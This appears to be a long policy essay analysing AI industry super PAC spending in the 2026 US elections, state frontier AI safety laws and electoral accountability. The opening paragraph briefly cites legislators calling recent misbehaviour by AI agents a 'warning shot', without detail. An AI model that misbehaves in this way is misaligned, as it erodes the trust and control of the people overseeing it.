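The best-known sponsors did not back down. On September 3, 2026, Bores, Wiener and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law, called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, under an independently verified agreement, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*. This proposal went well beyond the laws they had passed. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes recent misbehaviour by AI agents as "a warning shot to us all". Bores had already lost his primary, but Wiener signed two months before his own general election.

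Early in 2026, the White House pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won in June and promised to keep working on AI there, according to Axios. His case is good evidence that defying the industry need not end a career, even for a Republican. But most of the pressure Axios describes came from the White House, so it is a weaker test of the super PAC's threat.

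Illinois passed its AI safety law while Leading the Future was attacking Bores, even though the network had named the state as one of its first priorities. The threat of such spending did not stop every state AI safety law. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, so legislators who voted for it had less reason to fear the industry than Bores did.

There is less evidence that politicians gave way. The most specific claim, made anonymously, is that the super PAC frightened Hochul into rewriting the RAISE Act. Bores also said that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, according to Gizmodo (2026). If true, that would mean the industry's spending was affecting candidates the industry had never attacked. But Bores made the claim while campaigning against that spending, and a politician can avoid the subject in a campaign without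 dropping a bill.

Some AI bills failed in states where Leading the Future was active. In Florida, the network promised $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor, and an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted did not pass. The timing alone does not show that the two are connected. Donalds had signalled support for DeSantis's bill, according to Jenkins, and most bills fail for ordinary reasons such as cost, lack of time or disagreement between chambers.

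No legislator appears to have said publicly that they dropped an AI safety bill because they feared a super PAC. This is only weak evidence that the threat failed, because a legislator who gave in would have good reason to offer a different explanation, and a bill that was never introduced would leave even less evidence. It isn't evidence that the threat worked either, since no legislator would have said this if none had been afraid.

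The visible cases are also a biased sample, because politicians who defy a super PAC have reason to publicise it and those who give in keep quiet. The sponsors who spoke out in September had spent years on AI safety, so b was unusually high for them. Their persistence is weak evidence about legislators who were only considering adding their names to someone else's bill.

A better test would compare which legislators sponsored AI safety bills before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future named its first target. If the threat worked, legislators who planned to run for Congress should have been more likely to stop sponsoring such bills than colleagues who planned to retire. A similar drop in both groups would point to some other cause, such as Trump's order against state AI laws.

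## What the money won in the 2026 elections

Super PACs usually measure their success by how many of their candidates win. After the November 2026 elections, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, told an industry newsletter that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses a slightly different count and separates the easy races from the hard ones. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 contested ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

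A win rate counts every race equally, however much a super PAC spent on it. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of Ohio's Senate seat, and that he won anyway. Fairshake's win rate counts this as one loss, which a win by one safe incumbent offsets, even if that incumbent received only a small sum.

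### Comparing results with expectations

A better measure takes each candidate's result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, subtracts the candidate's chance of winning before the vote, and adds up the differences. Independent raters such as the Cook Political Report describe races in words, from "solid" through "likely" and "lean" to "toss-up", so an analyst has to turn each label into a number, for example by checking how often past candidates with that label won. The table compares two invented super PACs that each support ten candidates.

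| | Candidates' chances | Expected wins | Actual wins | Win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC A | Nine at 98%, one at 50% | 9.3 | 9 | 90% | −0.3 |
| Super PAC B | Ten at 50% | 5 | 7 | 70% | +2 |

Super PAC A has the higher win rate, but its candidates did slightly worse than expected given their chances of winning. Super PAC B's candidates did clearly better than expected.

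By this measure, Fairshake's record is close to what one would expect if its money had made no difference. If its 74 favourites each had a 97 percent chance of winning and its 18 contested candidates each had a 50 percent chance, it would have been expected to win about 81 races. White counts 84 wins, and luck alone would often produce a gap of three.

Even a large positive score wouldn't prove that the money caused the wins. Super PACs can pay for private polls and choose candidates who are stronger than the public ratings suggest. The ratings may also already reflect the spending. If early advertising turns a toss-up into a likely win, a rating from late October will include that gain, and the score will miss it. Citation Needed's *Elections* uses Cook's ratings from October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House, after the super PACs had done most of their spending.

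The national swing to the Democrats makes it especially hard to judge what the money won in 2026. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats (Friedman 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). According to Yglesias (2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*), the country voted a bit more than four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Any group that supported Republicans in close races was therefore likely to do worse than the ratings predicted, regardless of how effective its advertising was.

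Fairshake took the Republican side in all four of its contested general election races and lost three. It should have won two if each race was even. If forecasts for a single race typically miss by about five points, an unexpected four-point swing to the Democrats would cut a Republican's chance in an even race from 50 percent to about 20 percent. Fairshake would then be expected to win about one of the four, as it did.

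### The primaries

By late October, Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Cook's ratings predict which party will win a seat, not who will win a party's nomination, so they don't provide the chances of winning a primary that the better measure needs.

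After the June primaries, Leading the Future had supported 26 candidates whose races had been decided, and 25 of them had won. Public First had won 10 races out of 11, losing only in New York's 12th district. Yet Fortune (2026) concluded that month that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. That could be true despite the high win rates if most of the winners had not needed the help.

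The table shows Leading the Future's main contests in the three states where it claimed early victories. The amounts come from The Texas Tribune, White, and *AI & data centers* by PaidForPolitics, a site that compiles FEC filings.

| District | Candidate | Spent in support | Result of the primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th | Chris Gober, Republican | $748,000 | Won |
| Texas 19th | Tom Sell, Republican | $579,000 | Led the first round, then won the runoff |
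| Texas 8th | Jessica Steinmann, Republican | $511,000 | Won |
| Texas 32nd | Jace Yarbrough, Republican | About $130,000 | Won when the runner-up left the runoff |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | $509,000 | Won |
| Illinois 8th | Melissa Bean, Democrat | $1.1 million | Won |
| Illinois 2nd | Jesse Jackson Jr., Democrat | $1.4 million | Lost |

Six of these seven candidates won, but the one who lost received more than a quarter of the money. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's two strategists, told Fox News in the spring that "recent success across other primaries" had let the group expand. The Fox report credited the network with helping Bean and did not mention Jackson.

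Sell's race is weak evidence that the money mattered. According to The Texas Tribune, he won 40 percent in the first round, more than double any opponent's share, before the network had spent anything on him. Gober's race is the strongest case of the seven, because the network's Republican arm, American Mission, paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. Voters in a crowded primary may know little about any candidate, so that much advertising could well decide the result, though nobody knows how Gober would have done without it.

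La Shawn Ford, an Illinois state representative who had supported state bills to regulate AI and crypto, ran for a U.S. House seat in Chicago. Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million opposing him, but he won the Democratic primary, Fortune reported in March. He won the seat in November. Crypto money funded the attack, so his race is better evidence of whether such attacks work than of what the AI industry wanted.

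### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, but very little of it went to the contests that decided control of Congress. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which works out to about $3 million of $59 million.

The networks spent most of their primary money on races where the outcome was in doubt, though New York's 12th district accounted for $21.3 million of it. They became cautious after the primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Public First had spent nothing on the general election until a few days before that date.

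Critics told Sledge that the industry had discovered how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that a network seeking allies in both parties can support a Democrat in one primary and a Republican in another without affecting which party runs Congress. In a contested general election, it has to take a side and risks angering whichever party wins.

The table compares the two networks' final results using PaidForPolitics' figures, which run to November 11, and White's race reports.

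| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent for and against candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| General election spending in races with a declared winner | $6.8 million | $1.1 million |
| Share of that spending on the winning side | 69% | 77% |
| Largest contested general election race | South Carolina Senate: lost | Colorado 8th: won |

The $36.0 million is well above the $28.4 million that Leading the Future had spent by mid-October. By that figure, the industry's side also appears to have come closer to matching its opponents' spending than Gage indicates. Gage's industry total of $27.9 million is the same amount PaidForPolitics lists as spending *for* candidates, so it may leave out the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores. Adding the $8.2 million to Gage's total for all AI super PACs gives $80.5 million, close to White's $79 million.

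The network's largest spending in a contested general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to Stan. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

PaidForPolitics lists only the $2.3 million that American Mission spent on Graham. The other $2.5 million probably came from Building the Future, the network's super PAC for data centres, which the site does not include. Counting that money would lower the share of Leading the Future's spending on the winning side from 69 percent to about half.

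Public First's main contested race was in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel. Public First also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary in Alabama's 2nd district, but he lost in November even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party.

These results reflect the swing to the Democrats more than either network's skill. Leading the Future lost its biggest contested race while supporting a Republican, and Public First won its biggest while opposing one. Most of the Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. There were too few races for the better measure to distinguish skill from luck.

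Leading the Future helped Laurie Buckhout win the Republican nomination in North Carolina's 1st district in the spring, but she lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the autumn, and at least one advertisement attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026).

The safety side's most striking record should be read with the same caution as Fairshake's. Gage reports that all 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost, but Tomorrow Together works to elect Democrats, and 2026 was an exceptionally good year to oppose Republicans. On the other side, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that Gage describes as an ally of Leading the Future, spent about $2.1 million supporting Republicans in four Senate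 races and lost all four. The swing toward Democrats probably explains much of both records.

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The industry lost its largest bet on a contested race, but most of its general election money had gone to safe seats, and Public First's Republican candidates also did poorly. Leading the Future's strongest claims of success date from the primaries. It did not respond when Sledge asked about its general election strategy in October.

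White found that crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve contested races to be decided. The two industries' super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio. It is fairer to say that the AI industry mostly stayed out.

### Governors and state legislatures

State elections shape the content of state AI safety laws more than congressional elections do. In California and New York, legislators passed stronger bills than their governors would accept. A company that helps elect a sympathetic governor may therefore gain more than one that helps elect a dozen legislators.

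By August 2026, AI money in state-level races had passed $20 million, most of it from Meta and Google, according to Jenkins. Meta's super PACs spent more than $1.2 million of this on Texas primaries for state offices, including legislative seats and comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Data centres may have been one reason, because Meta owns campuses in Texas and the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for the 2027 session.

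Leading the Future concentrated on Florida, where it funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor (KERA News, 2026). Donalds had signalled support for the state's AI bill, so the network may have expected to persuade him later, or may have wanted a good relationship with the likely winner.

Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans in November. They were also on track to control the governorship and both legislative chambers in at least five battleground states, according to *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026). Full control could make more state AI laws possible, because a party can then pass bills without the other's votes. It doesn't guarantee strong laws, because the governors who resisted the stronger bills in California and New York were also Democrats.

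The legislators best known for AI bills had mixed results. Bores lost his race for Congress, while Scott Wiener and Ford won theirs, and Doug Fiefia won his June race for Utah's state Senate. Most of these were campaigns for higher office, where candidates face new voters and often several strong opponents. They are weak evidence about the larger number of sponsors who were only seeking reelection.

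A proper test would cover every legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill and ran again. It would compare their results with those of colleagues from the same party in similar districts, separately for states where Meta spent heavily and states where it did not. If sponsors did worse than their colleagues only in the states where Meta spent heavily, that would be good evidence that voters had responded to the advertising.

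### Does campaign advertising move votes?

Two large studies help explain why the networks might have won more in primaries than in November. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others, with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

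The main reason is party loyalty. By November most voters know which party they prefer, and the ballot lists each candidate's party. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. They also found effects when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify the voters who would mind.

Most of those experiments tested doorstep visits, phone calls and mail, so the study is weaker evidence about television, where super PACs spend heavily. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, covers elections from 2000 to 2018 for president, Congress, governor, state attorney general and state treasurer.

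Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, so comparing places with many advertisements to places with few would be misleading. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of the border between two television markets. People in such counties are often alike but see different numbers of advertisements because their stations serve different areas. The researchers also tracked how each county's vote changed as the balance of advertising changed.

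"The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections" found that advertising won votes at every level but had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential elections. Voters already know a great deal about presidential candidates, whereas an advertisement may be most of what they learn about a candidate for state treasurer. The advertising worked mainly by persuading people, not by getting more of a candidate's existing supporters to vote.

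The two studies disagree less about general elections than they seem to, because an effect too small for a field experiment to detect can still appear in data from thousands of counties. An effect that small could decide a very close race, but neither study supports the idea that a few million dollars could have saved Graham in a year when her party lost seats across the country.

Both studies suggest that AI money is most likely to change results in races that few voters follow. Up to late October, Leading the Future and Public First had spent 86 percent of their money in primaries, and Meta has focused on state elections. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw did not study state legislative races, but voters usually know even less about those candidates than about a state treasurer. The poor results in November are therefore not good evidence that Meta's state spending will fail.

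### Why pay for a safe seat?

Super PAC spending may influence what a winner does in office even when it can't change who wins. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent about $3.9 million supporting five sitting House Democrats: Ritchie Torres and Joe Morelle of New York, Rob Menendez of New Jersey, Jimmy Panetta of California and Greg Stanton of Arizona. Torres received the most support, about $1.1 million. White's *Election results* lists his district as solidly Democratic, and he won easily enough that the race was called within minutes of the polls closing at 9 p.m.

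Incumbents can see who paid for the ads supporting them. The spending may also discourage challengers in the next primary, the only election many members in safe seats need to worry about. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends this much and "may be afraid of making them angry".

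The goodwill of a few members of Congress can be valuable, because blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the goal may be "just to buy themselves a few friends in Congress". Even one ally could matter, since the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws by a single vote in May 2025.

Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, gave The Texas Tribune a different explanation. He thinks the super PACs support people who already agree with them, so the money changes who is in Congress but not how any member votes. On this view, spending on a safe incumbent buys very little, and new members have little influence unless their party holds the majority. The Republicans whom American Mission helped win safe seats will start in the minority in January, while the Democrats Think Big backed will be in the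 majority, which decides which AI bills reach the floor.

Voting records alone won't show which explanation is right. Suppose the House votes on preemption in 2027 and members whom Leading the Future supported favour it more often than other members of their party. Vandewalker could say that the money made them listen, and Roberts could say that the network chose them because they already agreed. What they said about state AI laws before the network spent anything would help distinguish the two explanations. A member who had opposed preemption and switched after receiving support would be much better evidence of influence than one who had favoured it all along.

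## Does the money stop voters from holding officials to account?

Election results alone can't show whether industry money has weakened electoral accountability. That accountability consists of voters' power to reward or remove officials for what they do, and the effect of that prospect on officials. A super PAC can fund a winning candidate whom voters would have chosen anyway, which leaves accountability intact. But if its spending makes officials afraid to pass laws that voters want, it weakens accountability even if it loses every race.

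### Punishing officials and choosing them

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (2012, first published in 1999), says that one person is accountable to another if the first is understood to have a duty to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or punish the first for how they do it. Voters can use that power to punish officials who perform badly, or they can try to choose officials who will do the right thing without any threat.

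Suppose most voters in a district want outside audits of AI companies but their state senator doesn't. The threat of punishment works if she votes for audits to keep her seat. Voters can also choose a better senator by replacing her with someone who believes in audits. The difference matters most when voters can't see what their senator does. A senator who supports audits only out of fear might vote for them in public and privately ask a committee to remove them, while one who believes in audits would defend them in private too.

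Fearon argued that voters care more about choosing good people than many theorists had assumed. Many voters support term limits, for example, even though an official who can't run again has no election to fear.

*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies a mathematical model in which some politicians always work for voters and others shirk when it suits them. Good long-run results are always possible in the model, but under some conditions voters never fully discipline the shirkers and have to rely on finding better politicians. The model's voters can observe how the incumbent performs, but real voters mostly can't do this for frontier AI, because states keep incident reports confidential and voters can't see a disaster that a safety law prevented.

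Political money can interfere with both kinds of control. Attacks meant to deter officials give them someone other than voters to fear, and spending on sympathetic candidates can change whom voters choose.

### Voters can't remove a developer

Voters have no power to dismiss the chief executive of a frontier developer, so they have to act through law and enforcement.

Suppose a large developer in California breaks its published safety plan. Somebody has to discover the breach, the elected attorney general has to sue, and a court has to impose a fine of up to $1 million. If the attorney general does nothing, voters can choose a new one, but perhaps years later and only if they have heard about the case. Even if every official acts, the company may decide that breaking the plan was worth the fine.

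Accountability can therefore fail even without political money, but money can make failure more likely, for example by paying for lobbyists who ask for smaller fines or more secrecy.

### The argument in five steps

A careful version of the case against the industry's spending has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Voters want stricter rules for frontier developers.
2. Officials who feared only voters would pass such rules.
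3. Industry money raises the cost to officials of passing them.
4. Nothing offsets that cost.
5. So officials regulate less than voters want, and voters don't punish them for it.

The conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. For instance, if few people choose candidates based on AI safety, officials could ignore the majority's wishes without any industry spending, and the money would be the wrong explanation.

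### Do voters want stricter rules?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing "too quickly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

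People who think AI is developing too fast may not support laws to regulate it, but AP-NORC also asked what the government should do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That goal is close to the purpose of the state AI safety laws, which count a model's escape from human control among the catastrophic risks. However, the question didn't mention any tradeoffs, and people could call as many goals important as they liked. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

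When voters had to choose in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully to manage its risks, and two in ten preferred developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. This is better evidence than answers to a question without a trade-off, because voters heard one of the industry's main arguments and most rejected it.

Voters in the same poll disagreed about who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28 percent, followed by state governments with 26 percent and Congress with 24 percent. Since 80 percent wanted care and 28 percent wanted the industry in charge, at least 8 percent wanted both.

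The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI, as did 43 percent of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive. But asked whether the federal government or the states should lead, 52 percent chose the federal government. The industry can fairly say that people who want more regulation don't necessarily want fifty states to write it. However, the poll didn't measure what people would prefer if Congress did nothing, as has been the case so far.

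Voters want more caution and more government action. National polls provide much less evidence of how large they think a fine should be or which incidents they think a company should report, and companies lobby over those details.

### Would officials act if they feared only voters?

An official gains votes from a popular law only if people notice it and consider it when they vote, which political scientists call salience. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 want audits of AI companies and 20,000 oppose them. Suppose 1 percent of the supporters would change their vote over audits, but 5 percent of the opponents would, perhaps because they work for technology companies. The official could then lose 700 votes by opposing audits or 1,000 by supporting them. An official who cared only about winning would oppose audits despite their majority support, even if nobody had donated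 anything.

Polls from 2026 seem to conflict on how much AI matters to voters, largely because their questions were different. The table compares a Pew survey from Daniller, Cerda and colleagues' *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) with results from PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) and an NBC News exit poll in Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

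| Survey | What it asked voters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2026 | Which one issue they would most like their candidates for Congress to talk about, in their own words | 29% named an economic issue; AI was not among the subjects that 4% or more named |
| AP Voter Poll, November 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | About 4 in 10 said the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy |
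| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | How much AI and data centres mattered in their vote for Congress | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

Voters can call more than one issue a major factor, so the economy could still have come first despite the 56 percent figure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. American networks usually share an exit poll, so this may be the same finding reported twice. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried only about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried about biological weapons.

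Other autumn polls put AI well behind the leading issues. In Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), written for Gallup, lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the top priorities. Smith writes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

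Officials respond to what they think voters care about, and in the spring of 2026 Congress didn't think voters cared much about AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to choose the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 percent chose AI or data centres, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. The exit polls suggest that the staff underestimated how much voters cared about data centres, but they don't show that the staff underestimated concern about frontier safety.

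Voters also had trouble finding a party that shared their views on AI. Pew found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest figure for any of the twelve subjects it asked about. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. The two parties' averages were close on safety and regulation and differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters who wanted to punish Congress for doing too little about frontier safety therefore could not do so by choosing the other party.

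The second premise is therefore doubtful. Officials who feared only voters would have had little reason to act quickly. Three states passed safety laws anyway, largely because a few legislators, such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, cared about AI safety. These legislators look more like Fearon's "good types" than like officials responding to a threat from voters.

### What the data centre votes were about

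In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. If alarm about frontier AI drove these votes, voters would be thinking about safety far more than Pew's July survey suggests.

*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Ohio land-use measures that set zoning rules, challenged rezoning decisions and amended city charters to restrict large data centres. Several passed with at least 70 percent of the vote. None of them would require a developer to test a model or report an incident, and a developer could train the same model in another town.

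The reasons people gave were mostly local too. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, campaigned for a moratorium on data centres until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, a list that did not include catastrophic risk.

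A Politico poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, measured more directly how much energy bills matter. It found that 37 percent of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support dropped to 23 percent if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. Concern about frontier safety wouldn't depend on the size of the bill.

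Some of the opposition probably came from a wider dislike of AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despised both the data centre boom and AI systems "that no one asked for". But someone who fears AI and someone who wants a quieter street can vote the same way, so the votes are poor evidence of support for a law like SB 53.

Disputes over data centres are much better evidence about accountability. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, voted to recall their mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre. On September 21, six weeks before the election, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits, but he still lost. Abbott may have had other reasons for the order, but it is what one would expect from an official who fears punishment by voters. Voters did this against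 some of the richest companies in the world, and despite heavy spending in Ohio by Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit.

Ballot measures also let people vote on one subject at a time. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A Republican in Ohio could reject a data centre and support the party on everything else. People voting for a member of Congress cannot vote on frontier safety separately from other issues.

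Newsweek argued that voters had punished AI boosters in Congress, noting that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had booster scores. But if most of the Republicans who kept their seats also had booster scores, voters may simply have been punishing Republicans.

### When few people are watching

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation for why the industry loses on data centres but often wins on the wording of safety laws. Culpepper studied disputes over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public wasn't paying attention. Politicians deferred to their expertise, journalists often adopted their view of the problem, and their lobbyists had few opponents. When the public did pay attention, politicians had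 a reason to learn about the issue and resist the managers.

The table applies the idea to decisions about AI. The level of public attention is a rough judgement.

| Decision | Public attention | Result for the companies that opposed regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre ballot measures, 2026 | High | Lost 40 of 41 |
| Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | Moderate | Lost by 99 votes to 1 |
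| Which incidents developers must report in California and New York | Low | Won narrower definitions |
| Outside audits in Illinois | Low | Lost, though OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the audits |

Culpepper's theory fits three of these cases well, but it fits Illinois less well because the audit there survived with little public attention. The theory treats business as fairly united, but in Illinois the two developers with the most at stake had left the opposition.

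If Culpepper is right, the industry gains more from spending on lobbyists than on advertisements. A super PAC that spends millions on one race attracts reporters, and their coverage draws public attention to the subject, as happened in Bores's race.

The theory can also become circular if researchers infer from a company's defeat that the public was watching. To test it on AI, a researcher could count the news stories published about each clause before lawmakers voted on it, then see whether companies did better on the clauses with less coverage.

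Industry spending raises the political risk of regulating AI mainly for lead sponsors who hope for higher office. There is little evidence that it has raised the risk for ordinary legislators who vote for someone else's bill.

### Do ordinary voters have any influence?

Some political scientists would say that American policy already ignored ordinary voters before the AI industry began spending on politics. The best-known evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated the views of people on middle incomes and of people near the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it.

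Gilens and Page found that affluent people's views and interest groups' positions both helped to predict whether a policy changed. Once they had accounted for these, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. Changes that 80 percent of the public favoured happened only about 43 percent of the time.

Critics answered that the two income groups rarely disagree. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they differed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's statistical method could understate the influence of the middle, because the effects of two groups with such similar opinions are hard to separate.

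The critics have the better case on how often the affluent get their way over middle-income people. But their figures don't support the idea that a large majority can expect to get what it wants, since the 43 percent applies whichever income group has more influence. Gilens and Page also used people near the 90th income percentile to represent economic elites. Those people are far poorer than Marc Andreessen or Dario Amodei, so the study can't show how much influence a few very large donors have.

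Its more useful finding here is that interest groups had less influence when they opposed one another, and AI developers are divided. Federal policy is also hard to change, which now protects the three state laws.

### What offsets the money

Safety-aligned groups spent at least as much on federal candidates in 2026 as the AI industry did, and public anger further offset the industry's money. The claim that nothing offsets that money was plausible in the autumn of 2025, but it is wrong about the 2026 federal elections. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that by September members of Congress were expressing more willingness to regulate AI, though perhaps not quickly.

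The premise is more plausible for state legislatures, where the safety groups have no known equivalent to Meta's super PACs. Lobbying over a bill's text may be even harder to offset, because opposing groups need to learn of a change in time to fight it.

Rival money also isn't a substitute for voters. Suppose one super PAC promises $5 million to any legislator who supports audits and another promises $5 million to any who opposes them. The two promises cancel out, and the legislator can go back to listening to constituents. But if the donors who support audits lose interest next year, the legislator will again be exposed to the other side's money, even if public opinion hasn't changed.

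### Cases that don't fit

Even if industry money beat Bores, voters could still choose someone who shared their views on AI, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law. The argument that the money weakens accountability would then have to be that the spending against Bores deterred other legislators from supporting such laws, and there is no clear example of that.

The changes to New York's RAISE Act are hard to explain mainly by election spending. Governor Kathy Hochul got the bill rewritten after months of lobbying, when Leading the Future had spent little on any election, though its first advertisements against Bores may have had some influence. California lawmakers removed the audit requirement from SB 53 when Leading the Future had only just launched.

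These cuts do support a narrower argument, that lobbying makes it harder for voters to hold officials to account, because voters had little chance to respond to private bargaining. Someone who heard that Hochul had signed the RAISE Act could reasonably have given her credit for the stronger bill that existed before the cuts.

Another difficulty is that AI developers are funding both sides. If Anthropic and its employees are paying for a campaign in favour of stronger rules, the industry as a whole can't be buying weak ones.

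This division gives voters more choice than a united industry would, but mostly between positions that some developer can accept. For example, a voter in Illinois who wanted the state to approve each frontier model before its release would have had no developer's money on their side. If Anthropic and its rivals someday agree on a weak federal standard, each for its own reasons, voters who want a stronger one will be in the same position, and the public will lose the disagreement that had helped to expose the details.

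### If all the money vanished

If nobody connected with AI had given or spent anything on elections in 2026, Bores would have avoided the attacks but gone without the larger sum spent to support him, and he might well have done worse. Legislators nervous about sponsoring a safety bill would have had one less reason to hesitate. The data centre votes would probably have had the same results.

If lobbying were removed as well, California and New York might have kept larger fines and a wider duty to report incidents. But the advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 also need donors, and without those groups there might have been no bill for companies to weaken. Both governors had doubts of their own, and President Trump would still have opposed the state laws. Most bills in Congress would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

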